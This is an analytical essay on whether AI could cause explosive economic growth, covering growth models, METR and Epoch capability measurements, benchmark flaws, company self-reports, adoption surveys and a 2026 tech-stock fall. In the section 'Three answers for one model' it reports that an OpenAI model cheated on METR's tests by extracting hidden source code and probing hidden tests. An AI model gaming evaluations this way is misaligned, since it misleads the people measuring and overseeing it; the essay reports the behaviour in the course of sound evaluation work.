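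A probability that small should make us suspicious of the model. When Roodman started the same model in 10,000 BCE, the median date of the explosion was 1527. He also fitted the model to the data up to a given year and checked how well it predicted the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was much higher than predicted, and all four figures since 1990 were lower. Two points on his fitted curve, $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, imply that the world economy should now be growing by more than 8% a year.

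The equation must fail before the date when it reaches infinity, for the same reason that von Foerster's population formula did. Roodman thinks the infinity marks the point where something the equation leaves out begins to matter. For example, the equation assumes that inventions spread around the world instantly. When he added natural resources that production uses up, modeled output exploded and then collapsed.

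Roodman concludes that growth is unstable over the long run and that AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion. His results support taking that possibility seriously, but the year 2047 deserves very little weight.

### Steady acceleration or a few jumps

The economist Robin Hanson divides history into phases of steady growth, with jumps between phases. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes three phases: before farming, from the invention of farming to the industrial revolution, and since the industrial revolution.

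Hanson wrote in 2000 that if the next jump resembled the earlier ones, the world could within a century enter a phase in which the economy doubled every two weeks or less. Doubling every two weeks would make the economy 67 million times larger in a year. He also considered a "slow" version, in which output doubled every two years for twenty doublings, more than in any phase so far. Even this phase would end after forty years, with output a million times larger.

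Three phases have only two jumps between them, far too few to establish a pattern. Cold Takes, which is sympathetic to Hanson's projection, calls it only a best guess and says there is no strong reason for the phases to follow any regular pattern. Still, the projection shows that an acceleration doesn't have to continue a smooth curve. If growth has jumped twice, it could jump again, but we can't say when without knowing what caused the first two jumps.

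### Two estimates of the probability

In 2021, before the AI boom, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at 10% or more. He estimated a chance of over 30% that human-level AI would arrive early enough and a chance of over one third that it would then cause explosive growth, and multiplied the two. Someone who is now sure that such AI will arrive in the next few decades could keep the second estimate and put the chance of explosive growth at over one third.

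He also gave at least a 25% chance that growth would slow to 1.4% a year, a rate at which output takes about 50 years to double. This could happen because population growth is slowing, which will also slow growth in the number of researchers, while new ideas keep getting harder to find.

Most economists would have found even his 10% too high. In the survey Davidson considered the best available, every expert thought it 90% likely that average growth in output per head would stay below 5% a year until 2100. Their average forecast was 2.1%. However, they rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10, and the survey showed them growth figures only for the twentieth century. It didn't mention AI, so their answers are weak evidence of what they think AI could do.

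In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) are more confident than Davidson but much more cautious than in the essay they published with Barnett in 2025. The paper gives three arguments for explosive growth.

Their main argument is that AI would make growth feed on itself. In their model this happens if:

β + 0.32 > 1

β is the percentage by which output rises when machines and AI workers both increase by 1%. The 0.32 is an estimate of how much productivity eventually rises when research effort increases by 1%, and it already allows for ideas becoming harder to find. If doubling all the machines and workers doubles output, β is 1 and the condition is easily met. It would still hold if β were 0.7.

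Their second argument doesn't need any new ideas at all, only cheap AI workers. They calculate that growth would exceed 30% a year if the cost of an AI that does one person's work satisfied:

cost ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000

where *s* is the share of output that the economy invests. If *s* is 20%, which is ordinary for a Western country, the limit is about $15,000. This is roughly what they estimate it cost in 2023 to buy enough computing power to match a human brain. But estimates of the brain's computing power differ widely. If it does ten times as much calculation as they assumed, the cost is $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Chip prices were halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold fall would take about eight years. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots, which AI workers would need for physical jobs.

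The third argument is that automation could raise output so much and so quickly that growth would be explosive for a while, even if it then returned to normal.

Erdil and Besiroglu then consider nine objections. They judge five unlikely to prevent explosive growth and the other four very unlikely to. Several unlikely objections can still add up to serious doubt. If each of the five had a 15% chance of being right, and they were independent, the chance that at least one was right would be 56%. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the objections to be right or wrong together, which makes that chance lower.

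They conclude that if AI can do nearly all work, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, and that an estimate below 20% on that assumption is unreasonable. In their introduction, they also give about even odds of both widespread automation and explosive growth this century. These two estimates are consistent only if automation of nearly all work by 2100 is almost certain. They say they find this plausible but leave the argument for it to other papers.

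### When some tasks hold back the rest

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching growth explosion in existing data. He argued that whether one is coming depends on how well information technology can substitute for other inputs. If computers were good substitutes for workers and buildings, firms would spend a growing share of their money on computers as computers became cheaper. He built a model of such an economy and ran several tests, and the results suggested that no explosion was near.

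He ran these tests before today's AI existed, when nearly every computer needed a person to use it. His results are good evidence that cheap computing alone doesn't cause explosive growth, but weaker evidence about machines that can do the user's job. Economists could repeat the tests as AI spreads.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford University warn about "weak links", the tasks that limit total output. These bottlenecks also depend on how well one thing can substitute for another.

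Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. It is zero for left and right shoes, since an extra left shoe is useless without a right one, and very high for two brands of petrol. Suppose half of all tasks are automated, the two halves are equally important, and the elasticity between tasks is 0.5. Total output is then:

output = 1 / (0.5/*m* + 0.5/*h*)

Here *m* is the output of the automated tasks and *h* is the output of the tasks that people still do, both compared with their level before automation. As *m* grows without limit, 0.5/*m* approaches zero and total output approaches 1 / 0.5, or 2. Unlimited production of half the tasks therefore only doubles total output.

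Erdil and Besiroglu use almost the same equation, but they assume that workers who lose their tasks move to the remaining ones. That doubles *h*, so total output quadruples.

| Output of the automated tasks | Total output if the freed workers don't move | Total output if they all move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as high | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 10 times as high | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 100 times as high | 1.98 times | 3.9 times |
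| Unlimited | 2 times | 4 times |

They answer the bottleneck objection by arguing that a large one-off gain is still very fast growth if it comes quickly. An economy that quadrupled in five years would grow by 32% a year during that time, even if it then stopped growing. If AI could do 90% of tasks instead of half, the same equation gives a hundredfold gain, which over a decade would be growth of 58% a year.

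The two columns differ more when few tasks are left to people. Jones and Tonetti consider a future in which people still do 5% of tasks, with an elasticity of 0.3. Their formula holds everything else fixed and gives a 3.6-fold gain in output. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives a 72-fold gain from the same numbers, because it assumes the whole workforce moves into that last 5%.

Jones and Tonetti's examples of such tasks include running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building, and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Some programmers could learn to do these jobs, but it is hard to imagine 95 percent of all workers doing so within a few years. The true gain would probably fall between the two figures and take time to arrive. This weakens Erdil and Besiroglu's reply, which depends on speed and which they consider the least robust of their three arguments.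 They also point out that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million AI workers, so production of the automated tasks would have been far from unlimited.

The elasticity matters at least as much as the movement of workers. Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI did all the mental work that now accounts for a third of the economy, without limit and at no cost. Output would rise by less than a fifth if the elasticity were 0.3 (the value they use), by half if it were 0.5, and to more than three times its present level if it were 0.75. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from studies of how well capital substitutes for labour, but that isn't quite the same as how well one task substitutes for another, and nobody has a reliable figure for an economy full of AI workers.

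### Physical limits, laws and institutions

Limits on energy and land would eventually stop explosive growth, but perhaps not for a while. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, and that towns and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow at least a hundredfold before either ran short, even with no gains in efficiency. At 30% a year, output would grow a hundredfold in less than eighteen years, so these limits would end the explosion within a generation unless people learned to produce more from the same resources.

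Factories, power stations and chip plants also take time to build. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and occasionally reached 15%, and Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help the world reach 30%. The economist Samuel Hammond is much more doubtful. In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), published by the American think tank FAI, he points out that China was growing from a low base. He compares this to driving a car, where a person can survive accelerating from 0 to 60 miles per hour in four seconds but not from 60 to 600.

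Laws could slow growth without stopping AI research. If courts, hospitals and schools had to keep people in charge, those jobs would limit how fast the whole economy could grow. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's most pessimistic cases, people still do a quarter of all tasks, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one third, and output rises eightfold. If that took forty years, growth would be only about 5% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the rules would have to last for decades across most of the world while each country had a strong reason to break them.

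They also doubt that automation will be slow enough to matter. Because the last tasks to be automated hold back all the others, automating them would bring the largest gains, so growth could be modest for decades and then very fast. They think full automation would take 30 to 40 years at the slowest, but they base this mainly on how much computing power different tasks need. Factories took about forty years to reorganise around electric motors that already worked, and AI could face a similar delay after it becomes capable.

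Hammond objects mainly to the mathematics. In the simplest model of self-sustaining growth, steady growth requires one number to be exactly 1. If it is slightly lower, growth fades, and if it is slightly higher, output accelerates toward infinity. He doesn't trust a forecast that depends on so fine a balance. This objection is weaker against Erdil and Besiroglu's model, which only requires β to be above 0.68.

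Hammond's argument is stronger when he questions the source of the 0.68. That figure depends on the 0.32, which economists estimated from human researchers in the American economy, where research productivity has been halving every 13 years. He expects the 0.32 to fall towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. Nobody can rule this out, because the number of researchers has never grown a thousandfold.

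He also thinks that countries are rich mainly because of their technology and institutions. People who move from a poor country to the United States immediately close over 40% of their wage gap with Americans, though they themselves haven't changed. So adding workers, human or artificial, doesn't by itself make an economy rich. A defender of explosive growth can answer that the first AI workers would go to countries whose institutions already work well.

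Consumers could also limit growth. A collector can buy hundreds of cars but drive only one at a time. Machines already pour coffee, yet cafés in Washington still pay people over $17 an hour to do it because customers like being served by a person. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people would probably insist on a human for only 5–10% of tasks. They add that chip production, energy use and military strength could grow explosively even if measured output didn't.

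Hammond still expects AI to speed up science and growth, perhaps dramatically, but only for a time. He struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year. His forecast is closer to Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument than it appears, because their definition of explosive growth would include a short burst that passed 30% for a single year.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Jones and Tonetti's paper is the most detailed recent attempt to base such forecasts on evidence about past automation. Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. These improvements raised productivity mostly because firms kept automating new tasks. If American businesses had stopped doing so in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023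 would not have happened.

Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks had been automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' estimated advantage in American business falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. The history is therefore less certain than the 87% suggests.

Jones and Tonetti then use this history to simulate the future, including AI's effect on research. If machines keep improving at the rate seen across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060. They describe even this explosion as "notably slow", because it doesn't happen until the last weak links are gone.

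Readers have drawn very different forecasts from the paper, which warns that its numbers may change. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) takes from it that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discusses a faster scenario, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger himself expects at least 30% by then, mostly because he thinks automation will come sooner. The forecasts differ so much because they assume different rates of AI progress, and we can't determine the right rate from a model of past growth.

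Other economists also disagree about the bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti list 2025 papers by Epoch AI and by Davidson and three co-authors that find explosive growth possible if AI automates both production and research. Benjamin Jones, another economist, argued that year that bottlenecks could limit growth even if AI automated research. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones argues that growth will accelerate only once AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. He adds that the same weak links could make the dangers arrive sooner, since a criminal with a powerful AI needs to break only one link, such as the banking system, to do great harm.

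Some forecasts of explosive growth can be checked now or within a few years. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (January 2026) reports that in 2001 Ray Kurzweil expected the American economy to grow by more than 3.5% a year from about 2002. Between then and 2024, it did so only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The article also quotes Elon Musk's forecast of double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and triple-digit growth within about five years. It uses a simple statistical model to project American growth from figures since late 2020, and finds that even one quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10% would be far outside the normal range. A quarter at 5% would not be, so it would be very little evidence of whether AI had started to change the trend.

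## What independent measurements show about capability and use

Growth statistics can't yet show whether AI has begun to speed up the economy, so checking the forecasts now requires looking at AI systems themselves and the firms that use them. Much of the information about both comes from companies that sell AI. One way to sort it is to ask which evidence would stay the same without the publicity. If OpenAI cancelled every launch event and interview, we would read fewer predictions of superintelligence, but GPT-6 Astra would still solve the same share of test problems written by outsiders.

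A figure deserves more trust if it passes these tests:

- Somebody outside the company measured it. A company can test its model in several ways and publish only the best result.
- The tasks were secret. AI companies train their models on much of the public internet, so a model may already have seen the answers to a published test.
- The people measuring chose their method in advance. Otherwise they can pick, perhaps without meaning to, the analysis that gives the most striking answer.
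- They stated the cost. A system that needs $5,000 of computing to do an hour's work won't replace many people.

Hardly any figure about AI passes all four.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizons are better than most measurements of AI capability. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR, a non-profit with about 30 staff, gets its money mainly from private philanthropies. The big AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash. METR keeps about 85% of its test tasks private and publishes the code for its calculations. Its time horizons don't account for the cost of the AI's work.

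METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and has revised it since. The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. METR published the figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 in January (METR, 2026), before it corrected an error. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

| Model | Year of release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
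|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
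| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours | Too long for METR to measure reliably |

METR's intervals are very wide, but the growth is much larger than the uncertainty. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, doubling every four and a half months. If GPT-4's horizon was at the top of its interval, 6.9 minutes, and Opus 4.6's was at the bottom of its interval, a little over 5 hours, the horizon still doubled about every six months.

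The measured speed depends on which tasks METR uses. In January it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, although GPT-5 hadn't changed. With the larger set, horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 109 days with the old set. Since 2019, they have doubled about every 196 days with either set.

METR's error helps explain why the latest horizons are the least reliable. A system's horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve of success against task length falls to 50%. METR penalized steep curves when fitting them, which made the curves too shallow and moved the 50% point to longer tasks. Strong systems pass most of METR's tasks, so their 50% point lies beyond nearly all the data. METR removed the penalty in March 2026.

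The corrected method can still give a model a lower score for performing better. Claude Opus 4.6 failed a few very short tasks. METR (2026) calculated that if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve would have been steeper.

A few tasks can also change a model's measured horizon substantially. On METR's private tasks alone, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the gap between this and its overall horizon came from a few public AI research tasks, on which it did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on those tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the rest would take.

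By spring 2026, METR's test had too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. A month earlier, Lee (2026) had suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete.

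### Three answers for one model

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June, cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

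| Treatment of the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Someone could quote the 11.3 hours to argue that progress had stalled, or the 270 hours to argue that it had exploded. METR's standing rule counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours, but METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

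METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before it appeared. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but admits that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. It asks readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight. Even with these limits, an outsider's measurement is better than the company's own.

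### The new tasks of November

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's latest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, after METR had added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

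If that is right, the trend is faster than Cotra, who now works at METR, expected in January. She guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, or one working week. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed, but models that had stopped improving couldn't have produced this result.

The models did much worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

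The companies' training methods probably explain part of this difference, since they reward answers that a computer can check. Rewarding a model for choosing a good research question is much harder, because it may take years to find out whether the question was good.

### What the horizons leave out

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's results show almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers. He says METR timed a small, biased sample of its own peers and used unrealistic tasks. METR admits in its paper that none of its tasks requires dealing with other agents and that very few penalize mistakes.

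The complaint about the sample matters little for the trend. If the people METR timed all took twice as long as a typical engineer, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. A bias that grew with task length would be more serious, and one of METR's researchers has raised this possibility because METR estimated the times for most of its long tasks.

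The tasks' lack of realism matters more. A software engineer may spend months on a project with colleagues who change their minds. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR looked only at jobs of a day or two. He also calls a 50% success rate a low bar, since a tool that fails half the time isn't reliable. METR agrees that some jobs would be worth automating only at a success rate above 98%. But it can't measure time horizons at a 99% success rate, because that would take around 300 varied tasks of each length.

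A 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and a system's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5 was therefore more useful than a 50% success rate suggests, but only to people who knew which tasks they could safely hand over.

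Most of the evidence also comes from software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied similar methods to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. METR found that time horizons grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length. Horizons for mathematics were about the same as for software, while those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were bad at seeing what was on the screen.

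Closing a gap that size takes five to seven doublings. If horizons double every four to seven months, the weaker skill is roughly two to four years behind. That is a long time for a company that needs to repay its lenders, though it is short compared with the career a young person is choosing.

### A broader index

Epoch AI's index covers more kinds of test and doesn't depend on how long people take to do a task. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) list scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The best score therefore rose by about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to o1, and by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra.

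OpenAI's own version of the index shows almost the same recent rate, 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT.

Naam's rule of thumb is that a gain of about five points on this index goes with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. Epoch AI estimates that scores have risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, the horizon would double about every four months, which is close to what METR has measured. This agreement is reassuring, although the rule is based on the same models that METR tested.

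*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the deeper objection that no scale of AI capability has units of constant size. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of heating at any temperature, but the step from 125 to 130 on the index might be a much bigger or much smaller improvement than the step from 160 to 165.

This makes it less certain that progress has sped up than that there has been progress. GPT-6 Astra is far better than GPT-4 on any reasonable scale, but stretching the top of the scale could make steady progress look like acceleration. Epoch AI adds that the three measures on which it found acceleration mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It found no acceleration on a fourth test, WeirdML V2, though it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models.

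### How single scores mislead

On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra received two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of puzzles that resemble video games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules, and people can solve all of the puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the model each puzzle and carries out its moves. The foundation's standard harness is the same for every company's models. The foundation got the higher score with a second harness, which had features OpenAI designed to manage how much of the game the model keeps in view. OpenAI then announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3".

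Both scores are accurate, but 62.7% is the right one for comparing Astra with its rivals, while 99.9% may be a better guide to what a customer could achieve with OpenAI's own tools. A headline that gives only one score and doesn't name the harness would mislead almost everybody. The best model had scored only about 0.5% when the foundation released the test in March, so either score is an enormous improvement.

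Sometimes the benchmark is faulty. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 real bugs in open-source software, and AI companies quoted their scores on it for years. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct fixes.

OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The faulty tests lower scores and the familiar problems raise them, so it's hard to say whether a score of 80% is too high or too low. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) now rates the benchmark "Flawed". Earlier claims that AI could do most of a programmer's bug fixes relied partly on this benchmark, as did claims that progress on it had stalled.

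### What AI companies report about themselves

AI companies know the most about how well their systems do real work, but outsiders can't check most of what they publish. OpenAI publishes the most detailed figures, which cover tasks its researchers actually wanted done. It reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, at the prices customers pay.

OpenAI gives success rates for tasks in two length ranges, which allow a rough estimate of a time horizon. The estimate below uses METR's formula and assumes the tasks take three and six hours, the midpoints of the two ranges.

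| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

After adjusting OpenAI's data for unclear instructions and broken tools, Naam estimates the 80% horizon at 16 minutes. He finds about nine minutes for similar data from Google. He calculates that forecasts based on METR's tests give horizons 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure. Part of the gap is to be expected, because METR times capable newcomers, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster.

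At 80% success, the table supports Naam's view that the gap is growing, since the horizon hardly moved in seven months. But at 50% it doubled about every five months, only a little more slowly than METR's trend. So OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at attempting hard tasks without becoming much more dependable on easy ones. (The 80% figures are the shakier ones, because they lie outside the range of tasks that OpenAI reported.)

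OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. These figures understate the progress if researchers handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, and overstate it if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents fail. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

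OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's people or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Staff clearly find the agents useful, but the trade was easy to make because it was hypothetical. They also said that people had come up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic's headline figures are more dramatic. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, but it used its own models to make the ratings. The share of code is also a poor guide to progress, since a model can write ten lines where a good programmer would write two.

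Anthropic gave more modest estimates of how much faster it was improving its models. According to thezvi, it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It later estimated 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. Anthropic had therefore not claimed a lasting doubling of its pace, even though Claude was by then writing most of its code.

METR then investigated from inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, interviewing staff and examining data on unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that share (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

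This is the best available evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but METR says it is confident faster growth in compute was not the cause. Readers can't settle the disagreement without the removed evidence.

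METR adds that progress may have been unusually slow in its comparison period, and that the index behind its estimate measures tasks that are easy to check. thezvi, who thinks the acceleration is real, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. We also can't conclude from one fast year that the pace will last.

METR was right to put little weight on the impressions of Anthropic's staff. In informal polls, employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, about six times METR's estimate for the company as a whole. Some may write code 12 times faster, but they still have to decide what to try next and wait for experiments to finish.

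### How far use has spread

The US Census Bureau doesn't sell AI and repeatedly asks firms the same question, so its surveys are unusually good evidence of how many firms use AI. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). A firm counts as a user whether it has automated its whole accounts department or has one clerk who drafts letters with a chatbot, so the survey shows that AI is spreading but not how much work AI does.

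McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI and would presumably have preferred a rise, which makes the flat result more believable.

Even so, executives may not know how AI has affected their profits. If AI cuts costs at competing firms, competition might force them all to lower their prices. Customers could then benefit without AI raising any firm's profits.

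Software is the best place to look for AI's effect on finished products, because AI is good at coding and programmers adopted it early. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match, so users were getting only a little more software that they wanted.

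The two percentages are consistent if writing code is only part of making a product. If coding had taken up about 36% of the work and became 2.8 times as fast while nothing else changed, releases would rise by 30%. The rest of the work, such as deciding what to build and checking that it is safe to release, would be one of the "weak links" that Jones and Tonetti describe.

There are other possible explanations. Programmers may be splitting the same work into more pieces, trying more ideas that they later abandon, or writing code for products that aren't finished yet. A count of releases also doesn't measure their quality, so AI could be improving software in ways that neither number captures. But it is a large mistake to treat the 180% as a rise in productivity.

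*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds no general loss of jobs, but it also finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. This could happen if firms keep their experienced staff but hire fewer beginners, whose tasks are often the easiest to describe to a machine.

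Comparing exposed jobs with other jobs removes the effect of a general recession, which would hit both, but not the effect of anything else that happened to the exposed jobs at the same time. Many of them are in software, where firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose. A 19% gap is large enough to worry new computer science graduates, but it doesn't measure how much of their difficulty AI caused.

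The best models METR has tested can finish tasks hundreds of times longer than GPT-4 could, so the rise in capability is real and not just publicity, at least for work with answers that a computer can check. AI use in the economy is wide but mostly shallow. A large minority of big companies report some effect on profits, software firms release somewhat more software, and young people in a few occupations may be finding it harder to get a first job. None of these studies has found widespread automation.

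## What a stock market crash says about the technology

In November 2026, METR reported that the best AI systems were finishing longer tasks than ever. That month, the Nasdaq-100, an index of mostly large technology companies, fell to about 20% below its early October record, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026). The fall is a sign that AGI is further away only if investors knew something METR didn't.

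A stock market crash may mean that investors have learned something discouraging about the technology. They lose money when they are wrong, and some of them see sales figures that AI companies don't publish. But share prices also depend on interest rates, debts, laws and competition, so a fall is evidence about the technology only to the extent that the technology caused it.

### How far a crash should move a forecast

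Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within ten years. She thinks AI shares have a 40% chance of crashing in the next two years if AGI is coming, and a 55% chance if it isn't. After a crash, Bayes' rule gives:

P(AGI within ten years, given a crash) = (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.55) ≈ 24%

If two years pass without a crash, the same rule gives 36%. Other people would choose other numbers, but to be consistent, anyone who would lower their estimate after a crash has to raise it if there is no crash. Otherwise they would already expect to lower it later, and they should do so now.

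Someone who dismissed the boom as hype can't then treat the crash as evidence about AI. The Nasdaq-100 rose by 90% between its low in April 2025 and its record in October 2026. On 25 November, after the fall, it still closed 57% above that low. Someone who based their AGI forecast on share prices would therefore have predicted an earlier date after the crash than they had in April 2025.

AI can also succeed without earning enough to satisfy investors. The Economist estimates, according to Kiplinger, that AI will need about $3 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 for the planned data centres to earn ordinary returns. If it earned a third of that, AI would be an enormous industry, but many of its investors would still lose money. The research firm Capital Economics predicted in September that the AI bubble would start to burst in 2027, yet one of its economists told CBS News that he expected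 AI to be transformative (*The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?*).

The table lists common causes of a fall in AI shares, with other effects that would help to identify each one.

| Cause of the fall | What else we would expect to see | What it suggests about near-term AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Bond yields rise, and other fast-growing companies' shares fall too | Very little |
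| Too much debt | Lenders charge AI companies more, and the heaviest borrowers fall furthest | Very little about what AI can do |
| Politics | Companies that still need sites and permits fall furthest | A possible delay |
| Competition | AI use keeps growing while profit margins shrink | Very little |
| Stalled capability | New models do no better on outsiders' tests, and customers won't pay more for them | AGI is further away |

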